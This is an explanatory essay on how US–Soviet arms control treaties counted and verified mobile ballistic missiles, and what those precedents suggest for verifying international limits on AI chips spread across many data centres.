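# Arms control rules for mobile missiles as a precedent for verifying dispersed AI compute

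## What mobile missiles and dispersed compute are

Mobile intercontinental ballistic missiles are long-range nuclear missiles carried on and launched from trucks or trains. Between 1972 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over how to limit them. The resulting treaty, START, provided for detailed counts of the missiles but still let each side hide them in a crisis. Governments may face a comparable problem with artificial intelligence. The most capable AI systems depend on large stocks of specialised chips. A state that treats those chips as a strategic asset and fears an attack on them has a reason to scatter them over many sites, which will make them harder for other states to count. The missile rules are an example of limits on something its owner has good reason to keep hard to find.

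### Missiles, silos and launchers

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts along an arc to its target. The US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to START, defines an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, as a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. That threshold is based on the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, according to the text of an earlier treaty, SALT II, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979).

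The missile carries one or more nuclear warheads, each inside a reentry vehicle, a shell built to survive the fall through the atmosphere. The START annex also defines "warhead" as a "unit of account". Each missile counts as carrying the number of warheads assigned to its type, however many it actually carries.

A launcher is a device that holds a missile, prepares it and fires it. START allowed three kinds for ICBMs in service. A silo launcher is a fixed shaft in the ground. A road-mobile launcher is a truck or trailer that raises the missile upright and fires it, and a rail-mobile launcher is a railcar that does the same.

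A missile silo is strong but can't move, so an adversary can photograph its construction by satellite, record its coordinates, and destroy it years later with an accurate enough warhead. A mobile launcher has no fixed coordinates to record. If one leaves its garage on warning of an attack and drives at 40 kilometres an hour for the half hour or so that an ICBM needs to arrive, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead wrecks every vehicle within 5 kilometres, it covers about 79 square kilometres, so the attacker needs at least 16 warheads to be sure of destroying one missile. These figures are illustrative, and real roads would narrow the search, but they show how mobility improves survivability, the chance that enough of a force remains usable after an attack.

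This calculation applies only to a launcher that has left its garage. A parked launcher is easier to destroy than a silo, and a single warhead could destroy a group parked together. Mobile missiles also take far more people to run and maintain than missiles in silos. By the late 1990s the Russian rocket forces, short of money and trained crews, kept no more than one or two regiments of road-mobile missiles in the field, while about forty stayed in garrison.

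### The SS-25 and the SS-24

Those regiments operated the SS-25, which Russians call the Topol. It is a three-stage missile with a single warhead and a range of roughly 11,000 kilometres. It uses solid fuel, so crews do not have to fuel it before firing. A seven-axle truck carries the missile inside a sealed tube called a launch canister. A mobile command post accompanies the launchers, and a crew can fire from points along its patrol route or from inside a garage with a sliding roof. The first regiment went on alert in July 1985. The Soviet Union had about 288 in service when it signed START in 1991, all built at the Votkinsk plant, where American inspectors were by then watching the gates. Russia retired the last regiment in December 2023.

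Each SS-24 missile carried ten warheads. The Soviet Union put some in silos and others on trains that included the railcars needed to prepare and fire them. The rail-based missiles were more confined than the road-mobile SS-25, but the Soviet rail network was large enough that searching it would have taken a long time. One hidden SS-24 launcher would have added as many warheads to the Soviet force as ten hidden SS-25 launchers, so failing to find one mattered more for verification.

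The United States, by contrast, planned mobile ICBMs but never put one into service, so START's rules on mobile launchers covered weapons that only the Soviet Union had deployed. The US State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the main text of START, lists one American missile, the Peacekeeper, as a type for mobile launchers. The United States also developed a small road-mobile missile, the Midgetman.

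### Chips, data centres and the case for spreading them

An AI chip is a processor that does a great many simple calculations in parallel, as AI models require. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings with heavy power supplies, cooling plant and fast internal networks. The computing capacity the chips provide is usually called "compute". Developers use it to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers over weeks or months using large bodies of data, and then to run the finished model for users, which is called inference.

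People who think about arms control are drawn to compute because it is the most physical part of AI. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, needs huge computing resources. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are objects that a state can count, measure and withhold. The brief estimates that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. That is about a millionfold increase over twenty doublings, so any limit written as a fixed quantity would soon be out of date.

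The supply of chips is also narrow, with one company, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, making approximately 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips by the Board's estimate. The brief dates from no earlier than December 2024, when a paper it cites came out. The 90% figure is little guide to how many buildings the chips end up in, because a state with a single foreign supplier could still spread its purchases across a hundred towns.

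Dispersed compute is AI chips spread over so many separate sites that a small number of strikes cannot destroy most of them. A state might disperse its chips mostly for the same reason it puts missiles on trucks, which is to help them survive an attack. If 100,000 chips are in one data centre, a single successful strike, or one act of sabotage on the power supply, could put all of them out of use. If the same chips are split among 100 sites of 1,000 each, ten successful strikes remove only a tenth, and the loss is smaller still if the attacker does not know where some of the sites are. However, the state must guard, power and staff every site, and chips that train one model together must exchange data constantly, which is easier within a building than between cities.

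Unlike mobile missiles, the chips in dispersed compute rarely or never move. They are protected because they are spread across many sites, some of which an adversary does not know about, whereas a launcher on patrol is protected even if the adversary knows where its garage is.

### What an agreement on compute could limit

One option is a ceiling on the total number of AI chips a state holds, wherever they are. Because chips differ in speed, and newer ones do more, the ceiling would need a conversion rate between models or would have to count computing capacity instead. The ceiling would allow a state to disperse its chips, but inspectors would have to check every additional site, and missing even one would make the total wrong.

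Negotiators could instead cap the chips or electrical power at each site. A satellite would have some chance of noticing a large breach, since a very large data centre is hard to disguise. But a state could comply with the cap and still own any number of chips by dispersing them across more sites. The definition of a site would also matter a great deal, since two halls on opposite sides of a road might count as one or as two.

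The third possibility is to limit an activity, the size of a single training run. The usual measure is the total number of calculations:

total calculations = chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

Ten thousand chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ calculations per second and achieving 40% of that rate, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations in 90 days. A quarter as many chips reach the same total in 360 days. Checking a limit on run size therefore requires knowing what the chips were doing and for how long, as well as how many there were. The Scientific Advisory Board describes a possible first step in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large run, and the companies that rent out compute would confirm the notice before granting access. This gives little assurance when a government owns the chips and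 wants to hide the run.

### Declarations, checks and what satellites can see

All of these limits need verification, which the Scientific Advisory Board defines as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. In arms control, verification usually combines a declaration, in which a state reports what it holds and where, with a check, in which the other side gathers its own evidence. START required both. Each party supplied data on its missiles, launchers and bases, updated the data through notifications, and accepted inspections to confirm the numbers.

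The declaration matters even when nobody trusts the state that makes it, because it gives inspectors a claim they can disprove. If a state declares seven launchers at a base and inspectors find eight, they have caught a violation. If they find seven, they have confirmed the count at that base but learned almost nothing about whether more are hidden in a forest 200 kilometres away. Likewise, confirming that a data centre matches its declaration would not show that the state has no undeclared ones. The Board says that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside verification, and it suggests audits, tamper-resistant software records, hardware that reports on its own use, and protection for whistleblowers. Experts disagree widely about how soon rival states could have a version of this hardware they could rely on. The most optimistic estimate the Board collected is that it could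 reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic is that it is impossible.

The first checks on missile limits were made from a distance. Governments had researched intensively how to verify limits without entering the other side's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account. The American-Soviet *Interim Agreement* (1972) left verification to "national technical means", a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment to defeat them.

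Satellites of the period could photograph silos under construction, submarines in port and bombers on runways. Other sensors picked up the data that missiles transmitted by radio during test flights. None of them could see through a roof or into a canister. In the 1980s, American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20, which had a shorter range and carried up to three warheads. The two governments resolved this by letting inspectors measure the neutrons coming from the canister. START later also combined remote sensing with inspection. It defined two items as "distinguishable" if they differed in ways that remote sensors could observe or, where those left doubt, in ways that inspectors could see for themselves.

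Satellite images of a large data centre show the halls, the cooling equipment and the electrical substation, and analysts can use these to estimate how much power the site could draw. The images don't show how many chips are inside or whether they are being used for training or inference. A few hundred chips in an ordinary warehouse would probably attract no attention.

Telling the other side where to look also creates a security risk. The Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security trade-off, and finds it sharpest where basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other sensitive information. A missile force could declare its bases and remain survivable, because its launchers would leave them in a crisis. Data centres can't move, so a complete register of dispersed compute would also serve as a target list.

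### The treaties

The missile rules came from five agreements. SALT II never took legal effect. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the United States did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, until the United States repudiated that commitment in 1986. START took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union broke up within months of signing it, and four successor states took over its obligations. New START set lower ceilings, including a limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Atomwaffen A-Z's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. "Deployed" meant in service rather than in storage or on test. New START dealt with mobile missiles more briefly than START had. New Paradigms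 Forum's *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* argued that the treaty's definitions covered road-mobile launchers but could miss a rail-mobile launcher with no missile on it.

| Treaty | Dates | Treatment of mobile missiles |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Interim Agreement) | Signed and in force 1972 | Froze fixed ICBM launchers and set no limit on mobile ones |
| SALT II | Signed 1979, never ratified | Barred mobile ICBMs for a short period, then counted them under the general ceilings unless the parties agreed to a ban |
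| INF | Signed 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of them mobile; set no limit on ICBMs |
| START | Signed 1991, in force 1994 to 2009 | Permitted mobile ICBMs, with a ceiling of 1,100 warheads on them and rules on bases, movements and inspection |
| New START | In force 2011 to February 2026 | Counted road-mobile ICBMs under the general ceilings, with no separate ceiling for mobile missiles |

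## Why a weapon that is hard to find is hard to limit

For much of the period between 1972 and 1991, American negotiators held that no treaty could safely limit mobile ICBMs, because neither side could count the other's. The reasoning has four premises:

1. A limit is worth having only if each side can count the other's weapons.
2. The two sides count by satellite, so they have to see the weapons in the places where they operate.
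3. An image that shows a weapon also shows where it is.
4. An adversary that knows where a weapon is can destroy it.

If all four are true, any limit the two sides can verify makes their weapons less likely to survive an attack. This matters little for a missile in a silo, because the adversary already knows where it is, but a mobile missile would lose its main protection.

At talks in Washington in March 1988, the American negotiator Paul Nitze said that limits nobody could verify would not add to stability or win support in the Senate, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He was discussing cruise missiles on ships, which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Obukhov, replied that verification should not hold up a limit, and repeated an offer to cap the nuclear-armed missiles at 400. So states can agree on a number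 before they know how to check it, but a government that needs the consent of a sceptical legislature will find this hard.

SALT I relied on satellites because both governments would accept them as a means of verification. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a 1964 American proposal to freeze both sides' missiles and bombers, which depended on inspections inside the other country. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. By 1972 satellites were good enough for the United States to drop its demand for inspections. Satellites could reliably detect launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers (Coe and Vaynman, appendix). The two cases also differed in the balance of forces. A freeze in 1964 would have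 locked the Soviet Union into a smaller force, but by 1972 it was ahead, with an estimated 1,618 ICBMs in service or under construction against 1,054 American ones (Aerospace Corporation, *Interim Agreement*, introduction).

Governments also understood early that information used to count weapons could help target them. A top secret American paper of 1963, which Coe and Vaynman quote, described the main Soviet objection to inspections as military, since access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and so improve an American strike on Soviet nuclear forces.

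However, knowing a weapon's position helps an attacker only while the weapon stays there. A count of weapons stays accurate for much longer than a record of their positions. If inspectors count nine launchers at a base on Monday, there are still nine on Friday unless new ones have arrived, but they could be a day's drive or more from the base.

START's negotiators devised a way to count mobile missiles and their launchers without tracking them in the field. Inspectors checked missiles as they left the assembly plant and counted launchers at the bases they returned to. The method depends on every missile passing through a monitored plant or a declared base, so it offers little protection against one that a state builds and stores in secret.

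### From a ban to a count

The United States first tried to avoid the counting problem by banning mobile ICBMs. A ban is easier to check than a ceiling in one respect, because a single photograph of a launcher is enough to prove a violation. Under a ceiling of several hundred, the observer would also have to count the other launchers.

During SALT I, the American delegation proposed that the Interim Agreement ban mobile ICBM launchers because limits on them would be hard to verify. The Soviet delegation answered that neither side had any, so a freeze should not cover them, and it also opposed banning them in a later treaty. On 20 May 1972, six days before the signing, the Americans withdrew the proposal and instead declared unilaterally that the United States would consider the deployment of mobile ICBM launchers during the agreement's five-year term "inconsistent with the objectives of that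 Agreement". The United States thereby warned the Soviet Union of a possible reaction but placed no obligation on it.

The American position was awkward because, eleven days earlier, the same delegation had said that future talks should reduce threats to the survivability of both sides' retaliatory forces, and putting missiles on trucks is one way to do that. In the same negotiations, the Soviet Union agreed to ban mobile launchers and radars for missile defence, according to the texts reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation. Its refusal on ICBMs therefore probably had more to do with the value of the weapon than with a general objection to banning mobile systems. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states generally resist limits on weapons of high military value, and a missile that can survive a first strike is certainly one of those.

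In SALT II the two sides agreed to a temporary ban on deploying mobile ICBM launchers and flight-testing ICBMs from them, set out in the *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (U.S. State Department, 1979). The ban on testing was probably easier to check than the ban on deployment, because a flight test is hard to hide and an army is unlikely to rely on a launcher it has never fired. The Protocol would have expired on 31 December 1981, about two and a half years after it was signed.

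Under an agreed statement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), mobile launchers would later be subject to the treaty's general limits on ICBM launchers unless the parties agreed not to deploy them. Each one deployed would have counted toward a total limit of 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Neither the treaty nor its Protocol took legal effect, but the two governments had agreed that mobile missiles would be allowed and counted by default. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Minuet* (1990), the United States refused to ban them around 1980.

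The United States returned to a ban on mobile missiles in its START proposal of 1 November 1985. Only the Soviet Union would have had to give up missiles, because its SS-25 had entered service that July. The stated objections concerned verification and stability, but officials also had a military reason to dislike mobile missiles. In a memorandum published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, President Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, told the defence secretary that the difficulty of attacking mobile targets had "profound implications" for American forces. He did not connect this with the proposed ban, but the difficulty of locating mobile launchers prevents both counting and targeting them.

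The administration found it awkward either to drop the ban or to defend it. Lehman, in *Memorandum From the Chief Negotiator on Strategic Offensive Arms*, warned Reagan that dropping it would give the Soviets an unearned concession. If Reagan reopened the question and kept the ban, critics in Congress and the press would accuse the United States of not taking arms control seriously. Lehman suggested keeping the ban while asking the Soviets how they would deal with the American objections.

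By March 1988 the United States was willing to reconsider the ban on mobile missiles if the two sides could solve the verification problem. Nitze told Obukhov that the features that helped these missiles survive made verification very difficult, but that it made no sense to design a scheme that unduly compromised their survival. He outlined a system in which inspectors would monitor missile plants, launchers would normally stay in restricted areas, and crews would give notice before leaving, with an exception for dispersal.

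Obukhov offered a separate ceiling of 800 mobile launchers. The Soviet side could open the roofs of launcher garages, perhaps once a year at each base, and gather its rail launchers at their bases for an initial count. It could also limit the spare missiles at each base and store them far enough away to prevent quick reloading. Almost all of these checks would be done at a plant, a base or a store, so both delegations had moved away from the idea that the count had to happen in the field. Nitze asked whether limiting warheads would be better than limiting launchers, and START eventually set its ceiling in warheads.

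Agreement in Washington took longer. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Powell told Reagan that August that some advisers had reservations about the administration’s recently adopted verification position. Under President Bush, the question also became tied to funding. In *Note From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft advised Bush to keep to one of the options before him on mobile ICBMs until Congress had acted on the American mobile missile programme and officials had resolved the verification concerns.

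In September 1989, two days before meeting the Soviet foreign minister, Secretary of State James Baker announced that the United States would change its position on mobile missiles, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Changes Missile Stand in Negotiations* reported. The United States would drop its proposed ban once Congress funded a mobile missile of its own, either the MX (the Peacekeeper) or the Midgetman, according to the newspaper's *U.S. Not Dragging Feet but Is Cautious on New Arms Pact*. An American missile would not have made Soviet ones any easier to count. Verification was a real obstacle, but the United States also wanted something in return for accepting a weapon that only its rival had.

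In the spring of 1990 the administration sought a narrower ban, on mobile missiles with more than one warhead. The Los Angeles Times reported that the administration had considered the idea a year earlier and put it aside, largely because Defense Secretary Dick Cheney opposed it. That ban also failed, and START allowed the ten-warhead SS-24 to remain on trains.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

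Arms control agreements are rare, even though they would often leave both sides better off than spending heavily on weapons. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, a fear that a state could remove by letting its rival's inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to do this because inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating also learn things that would help to defeat it.

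They set out the theory as a model of two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. A workable agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal so little that the monitoring state would still rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, which is the security requirement. Leaving out the discount that both sides apply to future gains, the condition for deterring secret cheating is:

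[s + d × (1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and d is the chance that the monitoring state detects a round that has not succeeded. R is the benefit the agreement creates, which the monitoring state can use as a reward and withdraw if it discovers cheating. G is the gain from having the new weapons instead of being caught, and c is the cost of trying to arm. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

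Suppose s is 10%, R is 10, G is 60 and c is 1. The temptation is 5, so the agreement holds only if the chance of detection is at least 44%. If the weapons are more decisive and G rises to 80, the required chance of detection rises to 67%. Suppose also that monitoring that detects cheating more than 60% of the time would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack. An agreement is then possible in the first case, with a chance of detection between 44% and 60%, but impossible in the second. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones precisely, but the example shows how two states that both want an agreement can fail to reach one.

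The model implies that if monitoring revealed nothing useful for war, some agreement would always be possible, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. It also implies that a ban can need closer monitoring than a high ceiling, because a few hidden nuclear weapons matter much more if the other side has none than if it has a hundred. This is an argument against the American preference for banning mobile ICBMs, though a few hidden ones would have mattered less when both sides had over a thousand other missiles.

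The INF Treaty of 1987 is Coe and Vaynman's main example of the trade-off becoming milder. The missiles it eliminated were small and their launchers could move at night, so satellites could not verify the treaty as they had verified limits on silos. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman recount that American officials later realised the same right would let Soviet inspectors into plants working on stealth aircraft and radar, and that critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because even a cereal factory would have been open to inspection. In the second round, the United States proposed access to one missile plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile was of a banned type but not how the permitted ones worked.

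Both governments accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders had also reassessed the risk of inspections, concluding that their generals opposed them more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. This change supports the theory but also complicates it. If leaders can decide that a severe trade-off is mild once they want an agreement, the trade-off may partly reflect political will, which makes it harder to tell whether the milder trade-off or the political will caused the treaty.

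The theory explains why moving the count of mobile ICBMs from the field to factory gates and bases mattered so much. A launcher's position on patrol is its owner's most important secret, and inspectors counting in the field would learn it. At a factory gate or a base, they learn the number of missiles but see only a location that the adversary already knows.

### Mobility, dispersal and concealment

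Weapons and chips can escape destruction in three different ways, and a declaration affects each of them differently.

| Means of survival | What the attacker faces | Example | Cost of declaring the item and its site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | It knows the item exists but not where it is now | An SS-25 on patrol | Small, if the declaration gives only the home base |
| Dispersal | It knows every position but has too few strikes to hit them all | A large field of silos, or a hundred known data centres | Small, if the attacker has already found the sites |
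| Concealment | It does not know the item exists | A spare missile in an unmarked warehouse, or chips in an ordinary office building | The whole of its protection |

Limits unavoidably conflict with survivability only when a weapon survives by concealment, because a state cannot count a weapon towards a limit while denying that it exists. If missiles survive by moving, the two sides can count them without tracking where each one currently is, as they did under START. Weapons that survive by being dispersed may not need to be hidden at all. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their silos for years while each knew where nearly all of the other's were, and an attacker still needed at least one accurate warhead for each silo.

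Mobility, dispersal and concealment often go together. A force of mobile missiles is dispersed once it leaves its bases, and camouflage nets make it harder still to find. But dispersal can also protect data centres that never move. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips at 100 sites, an adversary that learns one address can destroy 1% of the chips with one successful strike. If it learns all 100, it still needs 50 successful strikes to destroy half. Learning a mobile launcher's exact position reduces its chance of survival far more, because an attacker would then need only one warhead to be sure of destroying it, instead of at least 16.

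Revealing a mobile launcher's location does only brief damage, because the crew can drive away. A data centre's address stays correct for as long as the building is in use, so an adversary has years to map its power lines, recruit someone on the staff and assign a missile to it. A full list of addresses would also show which sites depend on the same substation, and a state whose 100 sites share ten substations is much less dispersed than it looks. A list that is harmless when the adversary can hit 20 distant targets becomes dangerous if it can hit 500 a decade later.

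How much a state loses by declaring a site therefore depends on what was protecting it. Declaring a very large data centre reveals little that satellites don't already show, but a small site may be protected only by going unnoticed. A state that relies on many such sites has chosen concealment as well as dispersal, so the original argument would apply to it in full.

Monitoring would reveal more than where the chips are. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He considers data centres and their power supplies fairly easy to see. The difficulty is inside them, where one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute,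 where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even summary records might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or its chips fail.

Daley also points out that an adversary can store these data centre records and analyse them later with better AI, so they could become more revealing over time, whereas old sightings of a launcher lose their value. He proposes that monitoring systems separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they have collected. He admits that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined government. He is also cautious about the comparison with missiles, because some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable. A state that expects a lasting advantage from winning an AI race may have no similar reason to accept limits.

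A neutral body could hold the address list and report only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman suggest third-party monitors as a way to avoid the trade-off, provided that both sides trust them. But they also describe how the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. A government that gave a neutral body the addresses of all its data centres would have to believe that no foreign intelligence service could penetrate that body.

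## Counting rules for missiles and for chips

A satellite photograph of a closed launcher does not show whether it holds a missile or how many warheads the missile carries. American and Soviet negotiators therefore limited missiles through counting rules, which set what counted towards a limit, how much it counted for, and when it began to count. Each rule replaced a fact that the other side could not check with an assumption both sides had agreed on. The total could differ from the real number of weapons, but both governments would reach the same total from the same evidence.

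### SALT II's type rule

SALT II limited launchers, so the two sides had to agree which launchers were for ICBMs. According to the treaty text at the Federation of American Scientists, if either side had developed and tested one launcher for firing an ICBM, every launcher of that type counted as an ICBM launcher. A launcher met this condition if it had contained or fired an ICBM even once. If a state had 100 launchers of one design and fired an ICBM from one of them, all 100 counted, even if the other 99 were for shorter-range missiles.

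The rule suited satellites and other remote sensors because launchers of one type look alike, and one observed flight test was enough to classify all of them. The treaty used the same method for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which had their own lower ceilings, including a limit of 820 ICBM launchers. One test with such a missile brought every launcher of that type under these ceilings. The parties simply agreed to count all launchers at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, under them as well.

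The negotiators made exceptions where the rule gave unreasonable results. The ceilings excluded test and training launchers and 177 old American launchers that were already partly dismantled. Counting by tests could also overstate how many warheads a missile carried. The United States had flight-tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but never deployed it with more than three. This did not affect a count of launchers, but a treaty that counted warheads by tests alone would have credited each missile with more than twice its real load.

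### What START counted, and from when

START treated a deployed missile and its launcher as a single unit, and assumed that every deployed launcher held one missile. According to the US government's commentary, FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, this stopped either side from arguing that an empty launcher should not count. A missile removed from its launcher but kept at the same base still counted as being in the launcher, so nobody counted it twice. An inspector who found nine launchers at a base, two of them empty, would record nine deployed missiles.

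The treaty made a similar assumption about the canisters that held Soviet missiles. It counted a canister as full from the time it first left the plant where the missile was installed until the missile was launched or removed for elimination. The canister provisions were a compromise between Soviet negotiators, who insisted throughout the talks that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile, and the Americans, who wanted rules they could verify.

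The main exception was for canisters that held training models. The treaty did not confine these to declared sites, so a satellite might photograph one somewhere unexpected, and the image would not show that it held only a training model. According to the American commentary, the owner was expected to clear up the doubt, perhaps by inviting the other side to visit.

START also set when each item began to count. A missile or mobile launcher counted from the time it first left the plant that made it, and inspectors could check missiles at the plant gate. A silo counted once builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after digging began if that came earlier, so a state could not keep a silo from being counted by building it slowly. The other side had some chance of seeing each of these events.

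Warheads were the hardest to count because the nose cone hides them. START attributed a fixed number to each type of missile. For existing types, the parties listed the agreed numbers in a data memorandum. For a new type, the number was the most reentry vehicles a missile of that type had carried in a flight test. If the missile performed the maneuvers for releasing a reentry vehicle during a test without releasing one, that counted as a reentry vehicle too.

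A state might still have tested a large missile with only a few reentry vehicles and added more later. For most new types, START therefore set a minimum based on the missile's throw-weight, the weight it can send towards a target, including the reentry vehicles and the device that releases them:

minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down

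The American commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Dividing 40% of the throw-weight by the weight of that reentry vehicle gives 4.4, so the missile counts as carrying at least four warheads even if its owner tested it with one. Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40% because some of its designs were less efficient, and a higher figure might have credited them with more warheads than they could carry.

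These rules tended to overcount weapons, but the rules for bombers led to an undercount. Some American B-52s could carry 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, yet each of the first 150 bombers equipped for such missiles counted as ten warheads. By the commentary's estimate, the bomber rules could leave up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet warheads uncounted. Both governments knew about the undercount, and it was roughly equal on the two sides. That probably mattered more to them than an exact total.

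New START later dropped the assumption about launchers. It counted a launcher as deployed only if it held a missile, according to the US State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*. This made the count more accurate, but no one could tell from outside whether a closed launcher counted as deployed. The treaty text reproduced by Aspenia Online (2010) shows that New START kept the canister rule and still counted missiles from when they first left the plant.

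### The limits on mobile missiles

Articles II and IV of the treaty, reproduced in NTI's *START I Treaty*, set the main limits. The parties had seven years to reduce their deployed weapons to the ceilings.

| What the limit covered | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Warheads attributed to all of these | 6,000 |
| Warheads on deployed ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles | 4,900 |
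| Warheads on deployed mobile ICBMs | 1,100 |
| Non-deployed ICBMs for mobile launchers | 250, with at most 125 for rail launchers |
| Non-deployed mobile launchers | 110, with at most 18 for rail |

Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 2,246 delivery vehicles and 10,563 warheads in September 1990, and the Soviet Union had 2,500 and 10,271. Both had to make large cuts overall, but neither exceeded the ceiling of 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs, so that ceiling limited growth without forcing reductions.

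The ceiling for mobile missiles applied to warheads, so the number of launchers it allowed depended on the mix of missiles. If a state had 36 SS-24s with ten warheads each, they would use 360 of the 1,100 allowed warheads. The state could then deploy 740 single-warhead SS-25s, for a total of 776 launchers. The maximum ranged from 110 launchers for a force of only SS-24s to 1,100 for a force of only SS-25s.

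This gave a state that cared about survivability a reason to choose single-warhead missiles. In the example, an attacker could destroy 360 warheads by finding 36 launchers, but had to find 740 launchers to destroy the rest, which were on single-warhead missiles. Using more launchers also gave the other side more to count.

### Spare missiles and rapid reload

A ceiling on deployed missiles means little if each launcher can be reloaded and fired again. SALT II barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying systems for rapid reload, and from storing more than one missile per launcher at launch sites. START kept the ban on such systems and also prohibited rapid reload itself.

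Reloading was a more serious problem with mobile launchers than with silos. Soviet planners prepared to decontaminate and reload silos over a few days, according to New Paradigms Forum, but past agreements recognised that a crew might reload a mobile launcher in less than four hours. A mobile launcher can also drive away after firing and be reloaded somewhere else.

START therefore capped the total number of spare missiles for mobile launchers but not for silos. A state that destroyed a silo launcher could still keep the missile as a non-deployed one, according to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*.

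The allowance for mobile spares was still generous. If a state filled it with 125 SS-24s and 125 SS-25s, they could carry 1,375 warheads, more than the ceiling for the whole deployed mobile force. The treaty therefore also controlled where the spares were kept. The maintenance facility of a mobile base could hold no more than two spare missiles of each type assigned to the base, and had to store them apart from its spare launchers. Separate storage facilities had to be at least 100 kilometres from any area where launchers for that missile operated, which at 40 kilometres an hour meant at least two and a half hours' driving before reloading could begin.

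The cap on spare launchers addressed breakout, a rapid move beyond the agreed limit. A spare missile adds to the first salvo only if it has a spare launcher. A state using all 110 permitted spare launchers (18 for SS-24s and 92 for SS-25s) could add at most 272 warheads to its mobile force from declared stocks. That is about a quarter of the 1,100-warhead ceiling, and both governments evidently considered it tolerable.

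### Choosing a unit for compute

A limit on compute needs the same kind of agreed unit. The simplest is the chip, because an inspector can open a server and count the chips inside, whatever they are doing. But chips differ much more than missiles of one type do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming processors have the same computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. If every chip counted as one, a state could triple its compute by replacing gaming processors with H100s without changing its total.

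Counting rules can instead weight each chip by its performance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure chips in H100-equivalents in a draft treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion calculations per second on numbers 16 binary digits (bits) long. They chose speed because they consider it more relevant to AI training than other chip features, such as memory.

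Chips can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so the draft also expresses the unit as speed multiplied by number length. For the H100 this is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A chip's score stays the same if it doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers.

Negotiators could also limit electrical power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Power requires the least access to verify, because satellite images are enough to estimate it at a large site. However, power use doesn't show how much computing the site gets from each watt, or whether it runs AI chips or ordinary servers.

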